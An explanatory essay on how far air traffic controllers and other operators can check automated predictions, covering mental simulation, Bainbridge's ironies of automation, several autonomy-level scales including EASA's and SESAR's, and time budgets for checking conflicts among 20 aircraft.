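# Levels of autonomy in AI decision support, and when operators can rely on predictions they do not check

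## What it means to check a prediction by mental simulation

A decision-support system is software that gives predictions, warnings or recommendations to an operator, such as an air traffic controller, a doctor, a driver or an engineer watching a power grid. Many of these outputs are automated predictions, which describe a future state of the situation the operator controls, such as two aircraft passing too close or a power line overloading. Systems differ in autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action they do without a human, and who can stop them.

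An operator relies on a system by acting, or not acting, as its output suggests. A controller who leaves two aircraft alone because no warning has appeared relies on the software just as much as one who turns an aircraft because of a warning. An independent check is the operator's judgment of the prediction, based on evidence other than the system's output. Reliance without such a check is unchecked reliance. The check that experienced operators always have available is mental simulation, which means imagining how the situation will unfold.

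### Running a situation forward

The best-known account of mental simulation comes from firefighting. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. The researchers had expected commanders to compare two options at a time, but they found signs of a comparison in fewer than 12% of the cases. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and chose the typical response. When it was doubtful that an option fit the situation, the commander often imagined carrying it out and looked for where it would go wrong.

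One of them arrived at a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside, no working doors and severed roof supports. Standard procedure was to pry the metal apart with a hydraulic tool. He spent a few seconds imagining pushing the roof off instead and lifting the driver out at a particular angle, with a sled under the driver's back. He ran through the plan in his head at least twice, and it worked each time. He then gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

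In another case, the commander's mental simulation missed a problem. A woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. The commander considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, imagined his crew turning her over, and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second standard device had the same flaw. He tried to think of a new way to use it and found nothing simple enough. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from the back with one buckle. This took less than a minute. But firefighters wear that belt over thick coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander had considered the angle, the strain on her back and the buckle, but not her size.

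*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Gary Klein's company ShadowBox Training, calls this step the mental simulation loop. The decision maker imagines the likely outcome of an action, then proceeds, modifies the action, or reassesses the situation. Collins reports in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a set of notes on Klein's book, that these simulations rarely use more than three factors. They also depend on experience. When an oil tank ruptured and burned at a rural pumping station, the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it and spent two days trying to work out what to do.

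These accounts rely on what people later remembered about their own thinking, and Klein and colleagues offer them as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model. Their subject also differs from this one, because a fire commander simulates a plan he thought of himself, whereas an operator checking an automated prediction starts from a conclusion that someone else's software has produced.

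Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, described mental simulation as part of situation awareness. Her 1988 definition, as reproduced in slides from SA Technologies, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Mental simulation belongs to the third level, so errors in the first two affect it. A controller who has misread an aircraft's speed will project it to the wrong place, even if they make no further mistakes. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and mental models, a person's working knowledge of how the system behaves, as a way around them.

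### Two aircraft and one crossing point

Air traffic control is a small enough example to work through completely. In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, controllers normally keep aircraft at the same level at least 5 nautical miles apart, and a predicted breach of this minimum is called a conflict. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, a page in an online aviation safety reference, describes how controllers scan for aircraft at the same level, rule out pairs that plainly will not meet, and work out how close the pairs that still look suspicious will get.

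For example, two aircraft suspected of being on conflicting paths might be at the same altitude, flying perpendicular tracks towards one crossing point. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. The first has 60 nautical miles to go and the second has 68.

The first aircraft reaches the crossing point after seven and a half minutes, when the second is still 8 miles short of it. The simulation has to continue beyond this moment, because the distance between the aircraft shrinks for another half minute as the second closes on the crossing point and the first begins to leave it. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives a rule of thumb for aircraft flying at equal speeds on tracks that cross at a right angle. Separation falls by 30% after the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, so a controller needs 7.2 miles at that moment to have 5 at the closest. This pair has 8 miles,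 so both aircraft can continue as they are.

A computer gets there with Pythagoras. Call the two distances to the crossing point *a* and *b*, and the two speeds *u* and *v*. After *t* minutes the aircraft have *a* − *ut* and *b* − *vt* left to fly, and the distance between them is the hypotenuse of that right triangle. Its smallest value over time is

|*av* − *bu*| / √(*u*² + *v*²)

If both aircraft fly at 8 miles a minute, this comes to 8/√2, or 5.7 miles. If the second aircraft instead flies at 492 knots, or 8.2 miles a minute, the numerator becomes |60 × 8.2 − 68 × 8| = 52 and the denominator 11.46. The closest distance is then 4.5 miles, so a 2.5% difference in speed reverses the answer.

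| Second aircraft's speed (knots) | Gap when the first reaches the crossing point (miles) | Closest distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 468 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 480 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 487 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 492 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

A controller can get the 492-knot case right without the formula. Another rule on the same page is that a 6-knot difference changes the gap by 1 mile in ten minutes. A 12-knot difference over seven and a half minutes therefore reduces the 8-mile gap by 1.5 miles, to 6.5 miles, which is under 7.2. The arithmetic is easy, but the controller first has to notice the 12-knot difference and believe that it will last.

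Wind makes it hard to project two aircraft's paths mentally. SKYbrary lists strong winds, of 50 to 100 knots or more, among the reasons controllers miss conflicts, because the same wind affects aircraft on different tracks differently. On perpendicular tracks, for example, a tailwind for one aircraft is a crosswind for the other. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues) assumes that controllers allow for this by projecting each aircraft between a minimum and a maximum speed. Even 12 knots of wind along the second aircraft's track can matter. If that aircraft's speed could be off by 12 knots either way, the closest distance could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.8 miles. A controller judging by eye then can't tell whether the pair will conflict, which is a reason to keep watching them or to turn one of them.

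The computer's prediction is also uncertain. A conflict prediction is less certain the further ahead it is made, so *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1996) models the errors as normally distributed and estimates the probability of a conflict. For illustration, if the error in the second aircraft's speed has a standard deviation of 12 knots, then when the display shows 5.7 miles, there is a roughly 28% chance that the true distance will be under 5 miles.

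Software clearly outperforms controllers in the number of predictions it can make. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and software can continually recompute the predictions for all of them, even when aircraft are climbing or descending and their ground speed keeps changing. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists extrapolating complex four-dimensional trajectories (three dimensions of space, plus time) among human controllers' weaknesses. It also describes them as strong problem solvers when they have accurate information that stays in view.

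### Checking, not checking, and being unable to check

Suppose a conflict-detection tool has processed this pair using an out-of-date wind forecast. It assumes the second aircraft is flying at 480 knots, when the actual speed is 492, so it computes a separation of 5.7 miles and raises no warning.

A controller who checks the prediction uses the measured speeds on the radar display to calculate the gap between the aircraft, and finds that it will be too small. Because this result conflicts with the tool's prediction, someone can find out which speed is right while there is still time to turn an aircraft.

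A controller who could check the prediction but does not has the same display, training and seven minutes as one who does. The tool has been right all week and other work is waiting, so the controller accepts the prediction and lets the pair of aircraft continue.

A conscientious controller may still be unable to check a prediction. The decision window, the time between the prediction and the last moment at which acting on it still helps, may be ten seconds long. The prediction may depend on data that never reach the screen, or the controller may never have learned to do the calculation. AI can add another obstacle. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) write that it is difficult or impossible to recognise a wrong output from a "black box", a system whose reasoning people cannot see or readily interpret.

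Only the controller who checks the prediction adds a second source of evidence. The other two would have left the pair of aircraft alone whatever the true speed was, so their agreement with the tool is no evidence that it is right. In a made-up example, the tool misses one conflict in 100 and a controller working from separate evidence catches four out of five of those misses, so one conflict in 500 gets through. If the controller goes along with the tool instead, one in 100 still gets through, even though a human has nominally approved every decision. On an ordinary day, when the tool is right, all three controllers do nothing, so nobody could tell from the log which one had checked.

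The evidence used to check a prediction has to be independent of the tool on the point being checked. A controller who redoes the sum with the tool's own 480 knots will catch an arithmetic error but miss the bad wind forecast. It also matters whether the operator forms a judgment before seeing the tool's prediction. Srivastava and colleagues attribute part of people's over-reliance on recommender systems to the lack of a stage where the human forms a judgment. In their experiment, participants recorded their own assessment before the computer's recommendation appeared.

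Qantas Flight 32 shows how useful a second source can be. In 2010 one engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the pilots worked through a flood of alerts, some of which sent them back to actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. They eventually set the list of actions aside and worked out for themselves what still functioned, and only then arrived at a workable plan for landing. They had more than 90 minutes, which is longer than most operators have in an emergency.

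Software can also serve as the second source. *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, describes a project in which one piece of software monitored the other automated tools by comparing their outputs with a map of known facts about the traffic. According to the project coordinator, the software reacted in simulations to outputs that did not match reality, which the human controllers sometimes failed to do. The article gives no error rates. Like a controller, such software can rely on the same bad data as the tools it monitors.

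### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how the line between predictions that operators do not check and predictions that they cannot check moves over time. Its examples come from flight decks and from process plants, such as chemical works.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automating the easy parts also takes away the operator's practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve quickly what they use often, and they build knowledge by trying things and seeing the result. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that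 the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge also argues that a working operator keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the plant, rather than raw data. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators running a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this knowledge and is usually called "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer follow the situation well enough to take over. Bainbridge reached this conclusion mainly by reasoning, with support from a handful of studies, and experiments on the loss came later.

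Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and nobody closely watches a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgment can be trusted. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her remedy is that where a human must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that a human can follow, even if these are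 technically inferior.

She cites mixed evidence on whether automation leaves operators worse off. One study found that pilots planned more when an autopilot flew the aircraft during an emergency on board. Another found that computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Checking takes attention, so an operator who checks everything may be better off without the system.

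Her argument applies quite directly to the two aircraft. Once a tool handles level flights on steady tracks, controllers no longer do that calculation dozens of times a day. Traffic that is climbing or avoiding storms remains difficult. SKYbrary warns that aircraft avoiding weather behave less predictably, and that the support tools may be less useful if a busy controller does not enter the new routes. So the controller's own projection matters most where the tool is weakest, but controllers have less and less routine work in which to practise it.

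Bainbridge advised giving operators some hands-on control in each shift, or simulator time if that was impossible. She thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment in training. She saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. She concluded that the automatic response to such failures must be reliable, whatever it costs, and that the plant should not be built if nobody can make the response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

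## How to describe a system's degree of autonomy

Two conflict-prediction tools can compute the same distance for the same pair of aircraft, but one shows the number to a controller while the other instructs an aircraft to turn. Engineers and regulators usually describe this difference with a scale of levels that runs from a human working alone to a system working alone. Several scales are in use, and they measure different things. Some rank systems by who chooses the action, others by who can overrule whom or by what job remains for the human.

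### Ten ways to divide a decision

The best-known scale dates from 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for a human and a computer to share a decision. The National Research Council used a later version in its 1998 report on air traffic control. In paraphrase, from lowest to highest:

1. The human decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
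3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human if it selects to do so.
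10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when an operator doesn't respond. Suppose a conflict tool proposes a turn while the controller is talking to another aircraft. At level 5 the aircraft doesn't turn until the controller approves, whereas at level 6 it turns if the controller hasn't answered when the countdown ends. The steps from 7 to 9 are much smaller, since they affect only what the human learns afterwards. The Council describes the levels as qualitative and relative, so the numbers are not measurements.

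A warning that two aircraft will pass too close does not fit naturally on this list because it is neither an option nor an action. The Council concluded that the list is best suited to describing how an action is chosen, and it added separate scales for information and for carrying out the action.

### One level for each function

The Council's information scale has six features. Software can filter data, send different data to different users, transform data (for example, turn positions and speeds into a time to contact), estimate its own confidence, compare sensors with one another, and respond to users' requests. A system at the top of the scale does all six to a high degree. The scale for carrying out an action has only two settings: the controller speaks the instruction over the radio, or presses a key and the software sends it.

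A high level of information automation can help or hinder an operator who wants to check a prediction. Confidence estimates and sensor comparisons give the operator evidence for the check. Filtering can remove that evidence, because the most complete form hides everything the software has classed as irrelevant. If the software wrongly hides an aircraft, for example, an air traffic controller can't see the mistake on the screen.

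In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model with four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, summarises them as information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action implementation. In a tool for air traffic conflicts, these are, in order, collecting radar positions and a wind forecast, computing how close the aircraft will get, selecting a turn, and sending the instruction to the pilot.

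The tool with the out-of-date wind forecast does all of the acquisition and analysis but has the lowest possible level of autonomy for decisions and actions. Its error can still leave two aircraft on course for a conflict. The four-function description at least shows where the error entered.

The Council also proposed an upper limit on automating decisions with uncertain consequences. Handing an aircraft over to another controller is predictable and carries little risk. An instruction to an aircraft is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the Council would limit such instructions to a lower level of automation.

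### Authority in EASA's levels

EASA builds on the four functions and adds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its March 2024 guidance has three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | A prediction on the user's display |
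| 1B | Supports the user's decision | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide, under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a user who steps in after an alert | Limited | One drone in a fleet, whose flight a supervisor can end |
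| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | |

EASA's levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning. A conventional program that uses Pythagoras's theorem to predict conflicts has no level, however much controllers rely on it. A system whose functions have different levels receives the highest of them, and that level stays fixed even when the system operates in a lower-level mode. EASA advises applicants to classify the main task rather than divide the system into small functions, because users are not meant to oversee some of those functions.

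EASA has since extended the scheme at both ends. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At the upper end, the agency released a proposed new issue of its guidance in June 2026, open for comment until 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the human is present remotely or not at all.

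*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the proposal's opening chapters, gives more detail on oversight at Level 3. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", a separate system does the monitoring in place of a person. If the summary is accurate, both arrangements rely on software to notice that something is wrong. A separate oversight system could do this well, as long as it didn't share the conflict tool's bad data.

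EASA is still developing its requirements. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving toward separate ones for different domains.

### Levels named after the human's job

The *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, names its levels after the controller's role. An "enhanced decision-maker" (level 1) makes every decision, using the software's overview of the feasible options. A "director" (level 2) evaluates and improves the solution the software has computed, and makes the final decision. A "supervisor" (level 3) decides which aircraft the software will guide and can override it. A "safeguarder" (level 4) supervises a system that works fully autonomously until it detects a risk of leaving its design limits. The system then suggests returning to level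 3 or lower.

The SESAR roadmap puts European air traffic management at level 0 in 2030 and level 2 in 2035, and aims for level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045. These levels differ from EASA's. At SESAR level 2, the controller has the final say on each solution, whereas EASA's Level 2 includes systems that decide and act by themselves under supervision.

A similar scale exists for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It illustrates its five levels with a single agent asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The request and the agent's model, tools and environment are the same at every level.

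As an "operator", the user plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as summarizing a page. As a "collaborator", the user divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A "consultant" comments on the agent's plans and drafts and can pause the agent, but may be unable to edit its work directly. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action. An "observer" has a log and an emergency off-switch. Since the agent is equally capable in all five cases, its developers can choose its autonomy separately from its capability.

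SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation for cars, and the most important difference between them is who must monitor the driving. Up to Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly, even while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. From Level 3, the automated system monitors the driving while it is switched on, although a Level 3 driver must take over when the system requests it. Two cars could therefore steer through the same bend in the same way and belong to different levels, because only one of the drivers has to watch the road.

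### Whether the levels show that an operator can check

The scales cover different functions and use different tests of authority. None of them measures whether the operator can check a prediction.

| Scale | Functions covered | Who holds authority | Veto or override | Operator's ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Choosing and carrying out an action | Human up to level 5, computer from level 7 | Time-limited veto at level 6 | Absent |
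| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Acquisition, analysis, decision and action, each with its own level | Depends on the level of each function | Depends on the level of decision and action | Absent from the levels |
| EASA | All four, combined in one level | User up to 2A, shared at 2B, system at Level 3 | Every action at Level 2, after an alert at 3A, none at 3B | Level 2A assumes that the user can cross-check decisions |
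| SESAR Joint Undertaking | Mainly decisions and actions | Controller up to level 2, shared at level 3, system at level 4 | Override at level 3 | Level 3 assumes that the controller knows something the software does not |
| Feng and colleagues | Planning and carrying out a whole task | Moves from user to agent | Takeover for a collaborator, approvals for an approver, off-switch for an observer | An open question for approvers |

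EASA's classification comes closest to covering whether the user can check the system's output. Level 2A requires that the user be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, while Level 2B requires only the ability to intervene. But the guidance places a prediction shown on a display at Level 1A, where the user has full authority and the definition does not mention cross-checking. So a controller can have full authority over both aircraft without any way to find out that the wind forecast is wrong.

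EASA addresses the human role separately from the levels. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The answer depends on the particular system and its operators, so regulators cannot determine it from the level alone.

The SESAR roadmap gives a reason for an override: the controller has some operational understanding that the software lacks. For example, a pilot might have just told the controller about turbulence ahead. Such understanding doesn't help the controller with an error in the software's calculations. A director also has the final say on solutions, but automation has performed all the supporting calculations, and the director would need time and separate evidence to find a mistake in them.

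Feng and colleagues recognise the problem and ask how to stop approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also think involving a user could make the result worse when the information is too complex for the user to understand.

One proposed test of an agent's level of autonomy measures how much help the agent needs from a user. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The smallest amount of help that suffices determines the level. If the required rate is 90% and an agent succeeds 95% of the time alone, it counts as fully autonomous. The test does not measure whether a user would notice the 5% of cases in which the agent fails.

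Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing by Degree* that levels of autonomy describe the amount of automation more than how engaged the operator must be. To add this information, they took an eight-level NASA scale, named each level and marked whether the human was in the decision loop, on the loop (watching, with the ability to intervene) or out of it.

The labels still depend on what the designer expects the operator to do. At the "task delegation" level, the human selects a task from the system's proposals, but the system goes ahead with its own choice if the human selects nothing within a set time. At the "play delegation" level, the system selects a predefined manoeuvre and gives the human time to veto it. The researchers class the human as in the loop at the first level and only on the loop at the second, but at both levels the system acts on its own choice if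 the operator does not respond in time.

The same happens in van Tuijn and colleagues' sample design for uncrewed naval boats. In the mode called "human-approved execution", the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires, so an action could count as human-approved even if no human had looked at it.

### The case against a single number, and for it

Critics of single-number scales point out that systems often have different degrees of autonomy in different functions. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) provides an example in its own scale. At Level 3, a spacecraft can handle its own faults without approval from the ground but must submit its mission plans and wait for approval, so one level covers two degrees of autonomy. EASA's rule of using the highest level has a similar effect. A conflict tool that normally only issues warnings, but can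 send instructions in one rarely used mode, is always rated at that mode's level.

A small trial by van Tuijn and colleagues also supports using separate levels to describe autonomy. Under increasing time pressure, two naval experts tried one interface in which the human selected tasks and another in which the system acted on goals. Neither was clearly better throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, which two other experts evaluated. Its system gathers and interprets information largely by itself and carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, but needs approval for safety-critical actions. No single level could describe this design. Four experts are far too few to establish that the mixture works better, and the researchers expect that operators might lose track of who is in control.

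Regulators still need categories. EASA wants one consistent reference for everything from aircraft design to air traffic control, partly so that it can adjust how much evidence it demands. Baker and Phillips regard autonomy as continuous but divide it into six levels to explain it to lawmakers, officials and the public. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. A developer who added a tool that could change a database would have to renew the certificate. Other developers could look up the level without studying how the agent was built.

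These are good reasons to have levels, and none of them requires treating a level as proof that a human is checking. European Union officials have run into this problem with the AI Act, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Popescu (2026), in *The EU’s New “High-Risk AI” Rulebook*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, describing a system as "assistive" or "human-in-the-loop" does not automatically exempt it from these duties, and what happens in practice also counts. The guidelines are not binding, but the principle also applies to autonomy levels. A level can determine which rules apply to a system, but establishing whether people can check it requires a description of how they use it.

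### Recording what happens in each function

That description can be fairly short. For each of the four functions, the person assessing a system records five things:

- who performs the function, in normal operation and in every other mode;
- who can stop or reverse it, by what means and until when;
- the decision window, and how much of it remains for a human check;
- what evidence the operator sees before the action takes effect, and which parts of it come from outside the system;
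- the fallback, including who starts it and what that person must be able to do.

In the earlier example of two aircraft on crossing tracks, the second is flying at 492 knots, and without a turn they will pass 4.5 miles apart in just under eight minutes. If the second aircraft turns 10 degrees to pass behind the first, they will pass 5 miles apart as long as it turns within 7.4 minutes. For a more comfortable 7 miles, it has to turn within 5.5 minutes. If we allow one minute for the radio exchange and the turn, the time left to decide is a little over six minutes for the 5-mile minimum and four and a half minutes for 7 miles.

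Suppose an air traffic service is considering four versions of a tool for such conflicts. The entries for acquisition and analysis are the same for all four. Software collects the radar tracks and the wind forecast and computes the closest distance. The controller has no practical way to keep a bad forecast out of the calculation, but can see the measured speeds on the radar display, which don't depend on the forecast. If the software fails, the controller has to find conflicts by scanning the traffic. The versions differ in the entries for decision and action.

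| Design | Who decides and acts | Who can stop the turn | Time for a check before the turn | What the controller sees before the turn | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Controller | Controller, by not ordering it | Just over six minutes | Warning, predicted distance, measured speeds | Controller finds the conflict and chooses a turn |
| Ranked advice | Software ranks the turns, controller chooses and sends one | Controller, by not ordering it | Just over six minutes | Ranked turns, predicted distance, measured speeds | Controller finds the conflict and chooses a turn |
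| Action unless vetoed | Software | Controller, within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Planned turn, countdown, measured speeds | Controller switches automatic turns off and takes over |
| Action reported afterwards | Software | Nobody beforehand; controller can order the aircraft back | None | Measured speeds, but no notice of the turn | Controller switches automatic turns off, takes over and corrects any turns in progress |

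The differences matter most when the tool predicts a conflict that isn't there. Suppose the second aircraft is flying at 480 knots, but a bad forecast leads the tool to assume 492. The tool then predicts a separation of 4.5 miles when the true figure is 5.7. A controller who receives only an alert can check the measured speeds and leave both aircraft alone. If the tool instead provides a ranked list of turns, the controller has to reject the whole list to do the same, unless the list includes "no turn". Even a controller who compares the listed turns carefully may choose one when none is needed.

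With the veto design, whether the controller can check every planned turn depends on the length of the countdown. If a check takes 20 seconds, a 30-second countdown leaves time for only one. Checking two planned turns that come up at the same moment takes 40 seconds, so at least one goes ahead without a complete check. The decision window is just over six minutes, so a designer could set the countdown to three minutes and still leave time for the turn. This option is easy to overlook if the description reads only "level 6, with veto".

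In the version that reports after acting, the aircraft has already begun an unnecessary turn by the time the controller hears of it. The controller can order the aircraft back, but by then it may be closer to a third aircraft. This is full autonomy, however detailed the report is, because no human checks the action before it takes effect.

The record is also needed to choose the EASA level, assuming the tool uses machine learning. The alert belongs at 1A and the ranked advice at 1B. The veto design belongs at 2A if the controller can cross-check every decision, but 30 seconds may not be enough for that. The version that reports afterwards could fall under 2B if the controller can intervene in every action, or under 3A if the controller steps in only after an alert. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

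The result is different when the tool misses a conflict. If it assumes the second aircraft is flying at 480 knots when the actual speed is 492, none of the four versions shows a warning, advice, countdown or report. The controller has just over six minutes to find the conflict, but nothing prompts a search. For this error, the entries about evidence and time are the same whether the tool is designed to alert the controller or act automatically. The record therefore needs another line stating who checks the aircraft for which the tool shows nothing, how often, and with what evidence.

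## How to test whether operators can still check the predictions

Only measurement can establish whether a controller is able to check the aircraft for which the tool shows nothing, given the traffic, screen and minutes available. An assessor's written statement that the controller checks them is not enough. Operators lose the ability to check in five main ways, which call for different remedies, so it helps to find out which one applies.

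### How operators lose the ability

Operators may have too little time to check a prediction. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a conflict tool that looks 15 minutes ahead, but each manoeuvre it proposes is valid for only 30 seconds before the software recalculates. In one mode, the controller has 30 seconds (an initial setting, which designers can change) to accept or reject a manoeuvre that the system would carry out itself. As with the 30-second veto described earlier, this limit comes from the design, not the traffic. If operators answer faster than anyone could do the check, or let proposals expire, the window may be too short. Planners who balance traffic days in advance have ample time to review automated recommendations, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and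 colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

Operators may not be able to see the raw data behind a prediction. In Pérez-Castán and colleagues' design, an AI system filters all the data that the conflict tool receives. Controllers keep their ordinary display, but if the filter drops a change of route, they may not know that the tool never received it. To test for this problem, an evaluator can ask operators which speed or forecast a prediction is based on. If they can only point to the prediction itself, they have nothing to check it against.

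Sometimes a person can check every part of a situation but not the whole, because too many elements interact. Switching off one power line changes the load on others, and grid engineers use simulation software as well as experience to work out the effects. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, an experimental agent that plans for many aircraft together. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the aircraft that constrain this plan, then the aircraft that constrain those, and optimises the whole group. The reason for a turn may therefore be an aircraft several steps along this chain. An operator who can check only the parts can judge each pair of aircraft correctly and still approve a turn that causes a conflict elsewhere.

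A machine-learning model may also use patterns that no person can follow. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the March 2024 guidance on machine learning, lists the limits of people's ability to understand a model's behaviour among the main challenges. Operators can sometimes still check such a model's predictions. For example, a controller can test a predicted distance with a rule of thumb without knowing how the software computed it. But if operators have no other way to work out the answer, they can't tell right predictions from wrong ones even with all the inputs and unlimited time, and they tend to give conflicting reasons for their guesses. This might happen if a model predicted an aircraft's climb rate from subtle regularities in past flights.

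Finally, the operator's skill may have faded, as Bainbridge expected. The symptom is that operators who used to do the task by hand catch errors that those who have only monitored the tool miss. In a survey by Jirak and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, some seafarers worried that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves. A test is needed to show whether this has happened on a particular ship.

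### A time budget for 20 aircraft

Before running an experiment, an assessor can estimate whether an operator could complete a check in the time available for the decision. Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft, which make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If a controller needs 2 seconds to look at a pair and dismiss it, a full check takes 380 seconds.

In the earlier example of two aircraft on crossing tracks, the controller had just over six minutes to find the conflict, and a full check would take nearly all of that time. By the end of the check, an aircraft flying at 480 knots would have moved 51 miles since the controller looked at the first pair. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of aircraft. With 40 aircraft, there are 780 pairs, and a full check takes 26 minutes.

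Controllers avoid most of this work by mainly comparing aircraft at the same altitude. If the 20 aircraft are spread evenly over five levels, each level has four aircraft and therefore 6 pairs, for a total of 30. Aircraft that climb or descend add comparisons, because controllers have to check them against traffic at every level they cross.

| Traffic | Pairs to check | Time at 2 seconds a pair | What the controller takes on trust |
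|---|---|---|---|
| 20 aircraft, no filtering | 190 | 380 seconds | Nothing about altitude |
| Four aircraft at each of five levels | 30 | 60 seconds | All 20 report their altitude correctly and stay level |
| One of them crosses all five levels | 46 | 92 seconds | The same, for the other 19 |
| Three from different levels cross all five | 75 | 150 seconds | The same, for the other 17 |

Filtering by altitude makes the check feasible, but the controller then relies on the altitudes without checking them. If the tool uses the same altitude reports, a wrong report could make both the controller and the tool miss the same conflict.

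The 2 seconds per pair is an assumption, and some pairs take much longer. If three of the 30 pairs look suspicious and need 20 seconds each, the total rises from 60 to 114 seconds. The controller also has to repeat the scan, since a conflict can develop just after they dismiss a pair. In the worst case, finding it takes another full round.

The controller needs separate time to check a proposed turn. To make sure that the turn causes no new conflict, the controller has to compare the aircraft's new path with those of the 19 others, which takes 38 seconds, too long for a 30-second countdown. Comparing it with only the three others at its level takes 6 seconds. Pérez-Castán and colleagues' software does a similar check. It tests each manoeuvre with an immediate start, a 15-second delay and a 30-second delay, and counts the solution as conflict-free only if all three are clear. But it uses the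 same kind of trajectory predictions as it did to find the conflict, so a bad wind forecast could affect both the conflict detection and the check.

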